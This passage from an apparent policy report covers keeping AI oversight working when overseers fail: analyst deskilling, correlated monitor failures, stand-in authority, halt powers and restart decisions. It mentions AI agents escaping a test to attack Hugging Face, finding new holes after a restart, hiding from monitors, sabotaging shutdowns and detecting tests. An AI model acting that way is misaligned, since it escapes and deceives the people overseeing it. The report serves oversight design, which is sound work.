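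Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, lost skills may return once people work unaided again. That would help a hospital that gives up AI permanently more than an overseer in an outage. The overseer's analysts would lose their tool suddenly, much like a Polish doctor on a day without AI, and may have only hours to restore a function. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in a theoretical paper, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. They accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but argue that in urgent work the delay itself is a failure. They call the evidence that AI erodes skills "convergent rather than conclusive", and a recent review of clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found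 direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

None of these experiments tested people who oversee AI models, and overseers' skills might decay faster or slower than those of the people tested. A doctor who removes a growth gets a laboratory report on what it was. Overseers seldom get such feedback, so their skills might decay faster. Their skills also go out of date, since the signs of trouble in one model may not appear in the next. On the other hand, an analyst who challenges the AI's findings all day may stay sharper than a pilot watching an autopilot. An oversight organization can check whether its analysts are losing skill by having them judge cases with known answers, without AI, every few months and comparing the scores.

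### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Firms often cite human oversight as their protection if an AI component fails. Shelby accepts this only if the firm has staffed the human alternative, the staff can still do the work without AI, and they do it often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional" because the firm has no alternative to the AI, even if its risk register lists one. Shelby wants a firm that discovers this to treat it as a major finding.

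A fallback that wouldn't work can be worse than an admitted gap. Suppose an overseer plans to have analysts read incident reports by hand if the sorting tool fails. Two of the analysts have since left, the others have never worked without the tool, and their passwords for the old filing system have expired. If the plan had listed no fallback, the director might have refused to rely on a single supplier. The overseer could find these problems in a morning by running a drill.

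Perez would legally require hospitals, banks and utilities to have a working fallback that keeps their essential services running when AI is interrupted. The rules for each sector would define the minimum level of service. A hospital would have to be able to decide which patients need treatment first, a bank to authorise payments, and a water company to maintain supplies. Perez finds that existing US emergency-planning rules for health records, electricity and banking require firms to prepare for incidents and recover from them, but don't require them to be able to deliver the service without AI.

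Perez wants the supervising authority to have such a plan too, so that it can act without the systems it may order stopped. Its staff can receive reports, order halts and inform the public without AI. Judging whether a model is dangerous is harder, because it may require searching far more transcripts than people can read. If staff can read only a tenth of what the AI normally searches, they have to leave the rest unread or reduce the amount that needs reading. The authority could reduce it by ordering developers to suspend their riskiest tests, or to remove agents' internet access, until the AI search is working again. To maintain a minimum service, the authority may therefore need to temporarily limit the AI systems it oversees, and the law would have to allow this.

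### Why duplication is not independence

Many organisations protect themselves against failure by having two of everything. Suppose two overseers each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same case only 1% of the time. But suppose 30% of each overseer's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a gap in logs that they share. If p is the chance that one overseer fails and c is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is roughly

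cp + ((1 − c)p)²

With p at 10% and c at 30%, the common cause contributes 3% and coincidence about 0.5%. The total of about 3.5% is three and a half times the 1% a planner would expect by assuming independence. The next table extends the calculation to three overseers, assuming that a common cause disables all of them.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two overseers fail | All of three overseers fail |
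|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

When 30% of overseers' failures have a common cause, adding a third overseer of the same kind helps little, lowering the joint failure rate only from 3.5% to 3.0%. Making the two existing overseers different enough that only 10% of their failures have a common cause nearly halves the 3.5% rate. Even a much weaker overseer can be more useful than a second AI monitor. Adding a team of human readers that misses 30% of cases, but for reasons unrelated to the AI monitor's, brings the joint failure rate down to 3%. That is slightly better than adding a second AI monitor that misses only 10% of cases but shares 30% of its failures with the first.

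The most obvious common cause of failure is a shared model. If two agencies both search transcripts with the same company's model, any type of deception the model misses will get past both, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Shelby compares an industry that relies on a few models to a monoculture, in which one disease can destroy the whole crop. Using models from different companies should help, but probably less than it seems to, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. An overseer can roughly estimate the overlap by planting test cases. If two monitors each miss 40 of 400 cases, they should miss about four of the same ones if their failures are independent, and about 14 if 30% of their failures have a common cause.

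Overseers can also fail together because they all rely on evidence from the developer, though this shared weakness is less visible. Anthropic's first search for break-ins overlooked a set of transcripts, and any number of outside experts could have studied the results without discovering the incidents in that set. Perez notes that an airline doesn't build its aircraft, but it has its own engineers and flight data to challenge the manufacturer with. Investigators independent of both can also examine an accident. By contrast, businesses that use AI cannot inspect the models, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate them, so both rely largely on what the developer tells them.

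Nuclear inspectors are in a stronger position than AI evaluators. Rost points out that they can count centrifuges and test for traces of uranium without being cleverer than the people they inspect. An AI evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The closest equivalent to physical evidence is a record that neither the model nor its developer made, such as a hacking victim's server logs.

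Reporting rules can also make evidence less independent. Under the EU's AI Act, a business that discovers a serious incident with a high-risk system must inform the system's provider first and then the authorities. Perez proposes that it inform both at the same time, so that the authorities don't have to wait until the provider has had a chance to explain. California and Connecticut now protect certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk, which provides another source of evidence besides the official account.

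Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its safety policy. In the passage Perez quotes, it anticipates that AI systems may do much of the research behind future risk assessments and may be good at obscuring evidence, so it says such assessments should meet very high standards of evidence. Perez considers this a poor response to a system that can tamper with the evidence. This criticism seems right, because reviewing falsified evidence more strictly does not make it accurate.

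### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading AI companies, with the same access as employees and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic has committed to the arrangement, and OpenAI has since done the same. Later that month President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that recommends an independent outside auditor or evaluator as one of four layers of control.

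Embedded evaluators could remove one common cause, because they would see the original records instead of a selection. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to cover the week of the Hugging Face attack. With an employee's access, they could also have examined the warnings OpenAI had missed in May and June.

But evaluators inside a company depend on it in other ways. Perez points out that the arrangement rests on a voluntary contract, not on law, so a company could decline to renew it after an embarrassing report. If the company's network goes down, or an agent takes it over, the evaluators lose their access. They may also come to see problems the way the company's employees do. A good contract would run for several years, let an outside body choose and pay the evaluators, and allow them to keep their working notes outside the company. Even then, an evaluator could publish a warning but could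 not stop anything.

Laws still give outside evaluators only limited support. The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can raise an alert about a general-purpose model, but only the European Commission can force the developer to give access. Connecticut will run a trial from 2027 to 2030 in which the state may approve up to five organisations to verify AI models. Developers don't have to take part, and the verifiers have no power to demand access from those that don't.

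### Government institutes and the money they run on

A government institute doesn't need a developer to pay its staff, but it does depend on politicians. Rost reports that AISI's mandate shifted twice within 15 months of its founding. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements. According to Perez, these covered Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026. An institute in one country could in principle stand in for one in another, but Rost reports that the United States has withdrawn from commitments to joint testing. National authorities in the European Union could also cover for each other, though 14 of the 27 member states had not named any authority to enforce the AI Act by the August 2025 deadline.

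The 2025 US government shutdown showed how suddenly public funding can stop. When Congress fails to pass a budget, federal law lets agencies continue little beyond work that protects life or property. The shutdown began on 1 October and lasted 43 days. The Department of Homeland Security planned to keep only about 890 of the roughly 2,540 staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which later helped write the guidance on control incidents. A law that shielded companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats expired at the same time. This was also a common-cause failure, because CISA faced losing most of its staff and some of its information after Congress missed a single deadline. The department's funding lapsed again in February 2026.

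CAISI faces the same risk because it is part of NIST and relies on yearly appropriations. During a shutdown, its testers can work only if officials decide that testing a model protects life or property. That would be easy to justify during an attack but harder for a routine test of an unreleased model, and a developer doesn't have to wait for the government to reopen before releasing the model.

Lawmakers could make the overseer's funding steadier by charging AI developers a compulsory fee and letting the overseer keep several months' worth in reserve. The US Patent and Trademark Office belongs to the Commerce Department, as NIST does, but it stayed open during the 2025 shutdown by spending fees it had saved. A formula would have to set the fee, so that no developer could lower it by threatening to leave or gain influence by paying more. Lawmakers could also state in advance that monitoring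 and halting dangerous AI systems counts as protecting life, so that this work could continue during a shutdown.

### What a reserve costs

Suppose an AI tool normally reads the 500 cases an overseer receives each day, and an analyst can read 40 a day without it. Reading every case by hand would take 12.5 analysts a day, including weekends, or about 4,560 analyst-days a year. If each analyst works 220 days a year, the overseer needs about 21. At an assumed $150,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $3.2 million a year. A manager could reasonably object that it is wasteful to pay 21 people to wait for a failure.

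Instead of leaving the analysts to wait, the overseer can give them other jobs, such as policy research or inspections that can be put off for a month, and have them read cases without the tool one day in ten. This practice takes 462 working days a year, roughly the time of two full-time analysts, and costs about $315,000. On those days the analysts read about 18,500 cases, or 10% of the year's total. If the overseer picks the cases at random and hides the tool's verdict until the analyst has decided, the practice also serves as an independent check on the tool. The value of that check would then offset most of the cost of following Bainbridge's advice to spend part of each shift on manual control.

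The arrangement works only if the analysts' other jobs can wait. If an overseer lists the same 21 people as its reserve for reading cases, answering the public and investigating incidents, they can't fully staff all three jobs at once. Skilled people are also scarce, and analysts who spend a month reading routine cases by hand can't test a new model during that time.

Spare capacity is valuable even when everyone is busy. If 21 analysts did all the reading by hand, they could handle about 184,800 cases a year, only 2,300 more than arrive. If a 43-day shutdown sent home 65% of them, about the same share as at CISA, nearly 14,000 cases would pile up, and the full team would need about six years to clear them. A team of 25 would have four more analysts than an ordinary year requires, but it would clear its backlog in about four months.

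How many trained readers an overseer should keep in reserve depends on what would happen if it stopped the AI system instead of relying on them. If a developer's internal test can pause for a week with little harm, the overseer can halt it until the search tool works again, and needs only enough people to decide on the halt and check that it worked. A hospital's AI system may have to keep running, in which case someone has to watch it around the clock, so the overseer should assign most of its trained readers to systems like that.

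## Who decides when the usual overseer cannot

Trained readers and spare tools are useless if nobody has the authority to act on what they find. Suppose only a regulator's director may order a halt, and the director resigns. The staff can still show that a system is dangerous, but any order they send has no legal force, and the developer will probably know it doesn't have to comply. Governments try to avoid this by deciding in advance who takes over, with which powers and for how long.

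### How power passes to a stand-in and comes back

Continuity planners have three ways to transfer authority. An order of succession lists who takes over an office when its holder can't act. It should name posts instead of people, so it stays correct when staff change jobs. At least one of those posts should be in another city. A delegation of authority gives someone else specific powers, and can take effect while the office-holder is still at work. Devolution moves whole functions to another team elsewhere.

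| Device | What passes | Usual trigger | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of succession | The office and its powers | The holder dies, resigns or stays out of contact for a set time | The holder returns, or a new one takes office |
| Delegation of authority | Only the listed powers | A date or event named in the document | The event ends, or the office-holder withdraws the powers |
| Devolution | Essential functions and the powers they need | The usual site and its staff are unavailable | The old team, or a new one, shows that it can do the work |

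Suppose a regulator's director goes into hospital. Under the order of succession, the deputy becomes acting director and can sign a halt. If the director is on a long flight instead, the deputy does not become acting director and needs a delegation that covers halts to sign one. Suppose a flood then closes the headquarters, and the regional office takes over incident reports and halts by devolution. When the headquarters reopens, its staff should collect a list of every order the regional office gave and confirm that their lines to developers work. The regional office should keep its powers until then, because otherwise there may be a few hours when nobody can order a halt.

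A stand-in overseer can act only if the law allows it. In December 2007 the US National Labor Relations Board expected to lose its quorum, so it delegated its powers to a group of three members. One member's term then ended, and the other two decided almost 600 cases over 27 months. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that two members had no authority to decide them. An AI developer could challenge a stand-in's order to halt in the same way, so the legislature should name the stand-in in the law that creates the regulator.

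### Two boards that lost their quorum

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from US federal employees who have lost their jobs or received other discipline. According to its *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory*, the board had no quorum from 7 January 2017 to 3 March 2022. Its administrative judges kept issuing initial decisions, but nobody could vote on petitions to review them. When the quorum returned, 3,793 cases were pending.

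The new members began with cases that affected many others, cases the parties had settled, and many of the oldest cases. They took about 18 months to halve the backlog, and nine of the old cases remained at the end of March 2025, three years after the quorum returned. New cases kept arriving and made up more than a fifth of the 4,852 that the board decided in those three years. The members also started slowly, issuing about 75 decisions a month in the first seven months, compared with 195 a month in the year to September 2024. The board lost its quorum again in the spring of 2025, after President Trump removed a member, and regained it that autumn.

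An employee who waits five years for a ruling suffers a serious injustice, but the board can still award back pay. Halting an AI system late may achieve nothing, because in the loss model a fast danger has about a 50% chance of becoming irreversible within a week.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and the chair left as planned. That left one member, Beth Williams, and the board could no longer open or close projects, as The Record reported.

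PCLOB had prepared for this three months earlier with its policy *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024). The last member to leave designates an acting director. If that member doesn't, the executive director takes over, with the general counsel and two deputies next in line, in a fixed order. The acting director can supervise staff, borrow employees from other agencies and buy services for less than $500,000. These powers end automatically when a new member takes the oath, and the new member doesn't have to ratify anything.

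This is a good plan for keeping the office running, but it preserves much less of the board's oversight. Staff can continue projects that a full board started. They can publish a staff report if every remaining member approves and the report makes clear that no quorum voted on it. Nobody may issue advice or findings for the board as a whole, or ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. If the last member left, staff could not issue oversight reports. An internal policy could not do much more, because Congress set the quorum by law.

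With only one member left, the rule that every remaining member must approve lets that person decide what the staff may publish. In April 2026 the staff published a favourable report on Section 702, the law under which US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Senator Ron Wyden told people not to "fall for it" and pointed out that Williams, the remaining member, had served in Trump's first administration, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board replied that it was following rules a full board had adopted. PCLOB's *Events and Press* also lists a later staff report that criticises how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats, so the staff have not approved everything the government does. But outsiders can't tell which findings a full board would have added.

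An AI regulator would need to keep at least one of its main powers when it loses its quorum. For example, the law could let any two of five members, or one member and a judge, order a seven-day halt, while reserving fines and new rules for a full board.

### Who may order a halt today

A stand-in can only take over powers that already exist, and few AI laws contain a power to halt. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards, company policies and international agreements, covering the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four apply to a service or its use, and they are two Chinese measures, a second Korean act and California's AI Transparency Act. In California,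 for example, a provider must revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the system's ability to label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

The survey covers only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. It leaves out, for example, vehicle codes and general powers such as export controls, which the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026. Governments can therefore stop AI systems more often than the count suggests, but they may have to use laws written for other purposes.

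| Law | Who may act | When | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The business using the system, or its human overseer | The system presents a risk or behaves unexpectedly | Suspend its use or press the built-in stop |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A national authority | It finds a breach or a risk | Require a correction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | It finds a measure necessary | Have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
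| Korea, Intelligent Informatization Act | The head of any central government agency | People face imminent physical harm | Require an emergency shutdown, unless there is good cause to refuse |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | The provider or developer, and the competent state agencies | A serious incident | Suspend or recall the system |

In the EU, no public authority may use the stop built into a high-risk system. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, but an authority may give the operator of a system that breaks the rules up to 15 working days to comply, which is far too long for a danger that develops quickly. But if one country's measure against such a system is found justified, every other member state must restrict the system too, so an active authority can partly make up for an inactive one elsewhere.

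Korea's law makes succession easy because any agency head can act if another is unavailable. But Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in an emergency, since no particular institution has to prepare to use it. The science ministry can only recommend that developers build in a shutdown function, so an agency might order a shutdown that the system cannot carry out. Vietnam's law divides the responsibilities most completely, and its agencies can step in without waiting for the provider to fail.

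New legal powers alone would not make it possible to stop every system. In 632 of the incidents Perez studied, a stop was possible in principle but the means or the authority was missing. Authority was missing in 506 of these, but in 30 of the 35 that involved autonomous agents, the technology was missing. The overall split depends partly on Perez's decision to treat most deepfakes as a legal problem, but that decision has little effect on the result for agents. Lawmakers who want agents to be stoppable therefore have to require a working stop mechanism as well as name someone to order its use.

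### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would do both. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by early October, when Perez reviewed it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

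The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if a company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or uses, and shut the system down. The government could also require milder measures, such as slowing the system or switching its work to an earlier version.

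The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding from a monitor, or engaging in unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would check that it had. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

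A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and failing to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. These deadlines are short enough for an emergency, but a mistaken halt could last for months because the bill sets no deadline for the court and no end date for the order.

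The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Government lawyers could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached the open internet, but they would have to win that argument during the attack. An unreleased model might also fall outside the bill because nobody outside the company uses it and it brings in no revenue. Homeland Security could close this second gap in its required yearly update of the definitions, but it would be safer for the sponsors to close both gaps in the bill itself.

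The bill doesn't name a stand-in for the Secretary either. US law has general rules for filling vacant posts with acting officials, but they are of little help if the Secretary is still in office but can't be reached. The bill also doesn't specify what happens if one of the officials the Secretary must consult can't be found. A short clause could name two alternates and let them act first and consult afterwards.

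### What the recipient of a report may do

Someone has to learn of an incident before they can order a halt. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a public safety agency if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report. Both states' rules cover a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Developers who fail to report face civil penalties.

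Perez points out that neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model. California's office can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but receiving it doesn't give any of them the power to halt the model.

The EU's AI Act requires AI providers to report serious incidents to regulators who can act on them. The provider of a high-risk system has up to 15 days to report to the national authority, ten if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can restrict the model.

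Most of these deadlines are still too long for a fast danger, which has a 78% chance of becoming irreversible within 15 days. If a European authority also takes its full seven days, the chance rises to 89%.

The US government has been trying to get reports sooner. According to Hoefer, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. NIST, NSA and CISA also accept voluntary reports. Hoefer warns that a candid report is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to show what a company knew and when. Lawmakers could let regulators use a report to order a halt but restrict its use in lawsuits. This would encourage early reports, but it could make it harder for victims to prove their case.

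A law should also name a second recipient for the developer's report. Otherwise, if the usual office is closed or hacked, the developer can meet its deadline by sending a report that nobody will read.

### A worked example

Suppose a national AI regulator has a 12-person unit that tests models. Software compares the unit's result files with an outside log every 15 minutes. At 6 a.m. on a Tuesday, it finds that someone has altered a result. An agent under test may have stolen a tester's password, and if so, nobody knows how long it has had access. The law that created the regulator covers this situation.

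| Term | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| Stand-in | A four-person team at the national measurement institute, in another city, with its own computers |
| Second stand-in | The nuclear regulator's software safety group |
| Trigger | Two failed checks in a row, unless a duty officer outside the unit cancels the alarm within 30 minutes |
| Powers | Demand records, receive incident reports, and halt for up to seven days any model whose test results are in doubt |
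| Excluded powers | Approving releases, cancelling earlier halts, imposing fines, making rules, and running or copying a model for any purpose except testing |
| Expiry | After 14 days, unless the legislature votes for an extension |
| Reviewing court | The administrative appeals court, where a duty judge must hear a challenge within 48 hours |

The second check fails at 6.15, and the duty officer doesn't respond. At 6.45 the power passes automatically to the measurement institute. The institute's team calls the regulator on a separate line and learns that auditors last compared the unit's files with an offline copy nine days earlier, and that the unit has tested four models since then. One of the four controls equipment for an electricity company. At 7.40 the team orders a halt, and the company switches to manual control, as it has rehearsed. By 8 a.m., two hours after the first failed check,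 the team has confirmed that the system has stopped.

The developer asks the duty judge to lift the halt because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. This is true, since the team knows only that the evidence of its safety is unreliable. If the law required proof of danger, the developer would win, and the stand-in's power would be useless whenever the tests were compromised. The law should therefore allow a halt of a few days on reasonable grounds to doubt the safety evidence, and set a higher standard for any longer halt.

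The stand-in needs three days to retest each model, or 12 days for all four, which fits within the 14 days. If auditors had last checked the files a month earlier, about 13 models would be in doubt and retesting would take 39 days. More frequent audits therefore also shorten the time a stand-in needs emergency power. The seven-day halts are still too short for the models at the end of the queue, so the stand-in should test the most dangerous ones first and ask the judge to extend the other halts if necessary.

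An outside auditor should decide when the evaluation unit is fit to resume, because the unit's systems may still be compromised and the stand-in may want to keep its new powers. The auditor certifies that the intruder is gone and that the unit can recognise planted examples of dangerous behaviour. The stand-in's powers then end automatically, as an acting director's would at PCLOB, even if the 14 days are not over.

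### Whether emergency power comes back

The main objection to fallback authority is that officials will abuse it or refuse to give it up, as they often have. In November 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran, and every president since has renewed it. Under US law, such emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them with a notice, and Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to end them.

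Research across countries also supports the objection. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This may be partly because the crises that lead to emergencies also weaken democracies. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity kill more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive more advantages in an emergency. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that human rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare.

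In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman accepted that governments need extraordinary powers after a terrorist attack, but proposed making those powers steadily harder to keep. The executive could act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. A governing party with 55% of the seats could therefore keep the emergency going for about ten weeks before it needed votes from the opposition.

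Ackerman's rule reverses the American default, under which an emergency continues unless a large majority ends it. The rule's weakness is that a minority can end an emergency while the danger lasts. In the worked example, 40% of the legislature could eventually leave the country with no working tests for dangerous models. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by applying the escalating majorities only to the stand-in's special powers and giving the regulator a deadline to rebuild its unit. They must also decide what happens to existing halts when the stand-in's powers expire. If the halts end too, a developer can wait them out, but if they continue indefinitely, the expiry date does little to limit the stand-in's power. The reviewing court could take over each halt for a fixed period and decide on the evidence whether to keep it.

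Limiting the stand-in's powers may matter even more than limiting how long it holds them. The powers in these studies let governments detain people, ban protests or rule by decree. A power to stop an AI system for seven days is much less useful to a would-be autocrat, though a government could still use it to punish a company that had criticised it or to silence a chatbot before an election. A power to take over a model and run it would be far more tempting, so the stand-in in the example may stop models but not use them.

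Court review is the best protection against a halt ordered for political reasons, but only if judges can see the evidence. Officials who cite national security may refuse to show the company their evidence. The law can let the judge examine secret evidence in private and hear from a security-cleared lawyer who argues the company's side.

### How to recognise a genuine order

A developer also needs to know that an order is real. In one case, an AI agent obeyed a false shutdown order from a stranger who had copied an owner's display name. Someone who could forge a regulator's orders could shut down a competitor or a hospital's systems. But if checking an order takes too long, a real one won't stop the system in time.

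One solution is to give several officials digital signing keys and require more than one signature. Suppose three officials hold keys, each is unreachable 10% of the time, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any one key in a year.

| Signatures required | Chance that enough officials are reachable | Yearly chance that a thief can forge an order |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 0.03% |
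| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the three officials to sign makes forgery about 100 times less likely than requiring only one, but it leaves the regulator unable to act about 3% of the time. Requiring all three would leave it unable to act more than a quarter of the time, which is far too often for an emergency power. These figures no longer hold if the officials keep their keys on the same network or travel to the same conference.

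The stand-in needs its own signing keys, and developers must receive the matching verification keys in advance. Otherwise the stand-in's first order will come from an unfamiliar office during an emergency, and careful developers will suspect fraud. Developers should also confirm the order by calling a number they already have, as banks do with unusual payments.

### When two people claim the same power

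A genuine signature on an order doesn't prove that the signer still holds office. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered PCLOB to treat LeBlanc and Felten as members again. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court above it, suspended that order on 1 July. For 41 days the two men were members by court order, while the government maintained that the president had removed them. If PCLOB had been able to halt AI systems, a company that received a halt order from the two men during those weeks would have had to guess whether to obey it.

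The judges put the appeal on hold to wait for a Supreme Court case about another agency, as recorded in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies without limit, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. PCLOB's own case apparently remained undecided in November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, called on the appeals court to protect the board. The district court's order would have let Felten serve until 29 January 2026 at the latest, so a ruling in his favour now could not give him back the time he lost.

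An AI law can make such disputes less dangerous, though it can't prevent them. It could require developers to obey a properly signed halt from either claimant for up to 72 hours, and let only the reviewing court lift it early. The worst outcome would then usually be an unnecessary three-day halt. To stop a claimant from renewing the halt indefinitely, the law could allow each claimant only one halt per system until the court decides who holds the office. It should also protect developers from being sued for obeying, in good faith, an order that turns out to be invalid.

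Systems that supply essentials such as electricity or medical care need an exception that lets the company switch to its fallback first and then get a ruling from the duty judge within hours.

### When the government is the failed overseer

A stand-in inside the government helps little when the government itself is the problem. After the 2026 ruling, a US president who can fire the members of an AI commission can probably also fire their stand-ins. Congress can still make a removal more visible, for instance by requiring the president to give reasons, but it may no longer be able to prevent one.

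Courts can sometimes act in the government's place. They stopped the AI system in 41 of the incidents Perez studied, and 28 of those stops rested on public law. One involved an automated Australian programme that sent welfare recipients false demands for money. The government ran the programme and was also responsible for checking that it was legal. In November 2019 the Federal Court set aside one woman's debt, and the government soon changed the programme and later repaid people. But the automated demands had been going out for more than three years before the ruling. Courts also have to wait for someone to sue, which won't happen if nobody has noticed the agent.

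When the usual overseer can't act, other bodies have some of the power needed to step in. A state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking state law. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, can investigate federal agencies, and a president can't fire its head. But Congress can't simply give the office the power to order halts, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The European Commission can order a model off the European market, but it can't shut down a model running in the United States.

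Lawmakers can prepare for a government shutdown by making permits expire. Suppose a developer may run its most dangerous internal tests only with a permit that the regulator renews every 30 days, after checking that its own monitoring works. If the regulator closes, the permits lapse and the tests stop without anyone ordering it. Every permit would expire during a shutdown as long as the 43-day one in 2025. Stopping tests that serve no customers would be acceptable, but stopping an AI system that helps run a hospital would be dangerous, so those systems would need a different rule. Companies would also press Congress to fund the regulator, which they have little reason to do when its closure lets them work unsupervised.

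An expiring permit doesn't protect against a government that wants to keep a dangerous system running, because the government can order the regulator to renew the permit. Stopping the system would then depend on people the government doesn't control, such as judges, state officials, foreign regulators and the developer's own staff. They can act only if they know what is happening, so lawmakers should require developers to send incident reports to at least one recipient outside the national executive, such as a state agency or a legislative committee with an opposition majority.

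## Deciding when an AI system may resume

Whoever orders a halt, or takes over responsibility for one when the overseer is absent, must eventually decide whether to lift it. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests too early, and agents escaped the next day.

Before restarting an AI system, the overseer has to decide what to fix, what evidence would show that the fix works, who certifies that evidence, and in what stages the system gets back its work and permissions. OpenAI's July restart failed on the first decision because the company closed only the holes its agents had used, and the agents were good at finding others.

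### Who owns the decision

Perez found that none of the forty instruments in the survey fully explains when a stopped system may run again. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers promise to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable. But the developer judges which risks are acceptable, so presumably it also decides when the model may return.

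The companies' published policies are no clearer. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used safety policies, risk reports and laws to reconstruct who controls what at a typical AI company. They found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model already in use inside the company, though senior safety staff may approve temporary internal use before an audit is complete. Companies may well have given someone the power to pause or restrict models without publishing it. If they haven't, nobody in particular is responsible for setting the conditions of a restart either.

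It helps to separate certifying a system's condition from deciding whether to resume it. A certifier attests to facts, such as that the agents can no longer reach the internet. Someone else then decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Johnson reports that the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to hear about the risks before deciding. That makes sense for the decision, because an executive who makes it can't later blame an engineer for it. But executives are poor certifiers, because they answer for the revenue lost while a system is halted.

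The engineers who built the fix shouldn't certify it either, nor should the team whose monitoring missed the original failure. The agencies recommend independent outside auditors. Johnson notes that critics already think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established security firms. Both kinds of auditor could review a restart, because a security firm knows how to find a back door in a network and METR knows more about how a model might behave once it is running again.

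### The ten practices and the one about recovery

NIST, NSA and CISA group their ten voluntary practices into five stages. Only one practice is about restarting, but most of the other nine produce something that a person deciding on a restart will need.

| Stage | Practices | Use in a restart decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. An organisation and staff ready to respond | A list of limits to check, and people who have rehearsed checking them |
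| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Grounds for believing that the misbehaviour has stopped |
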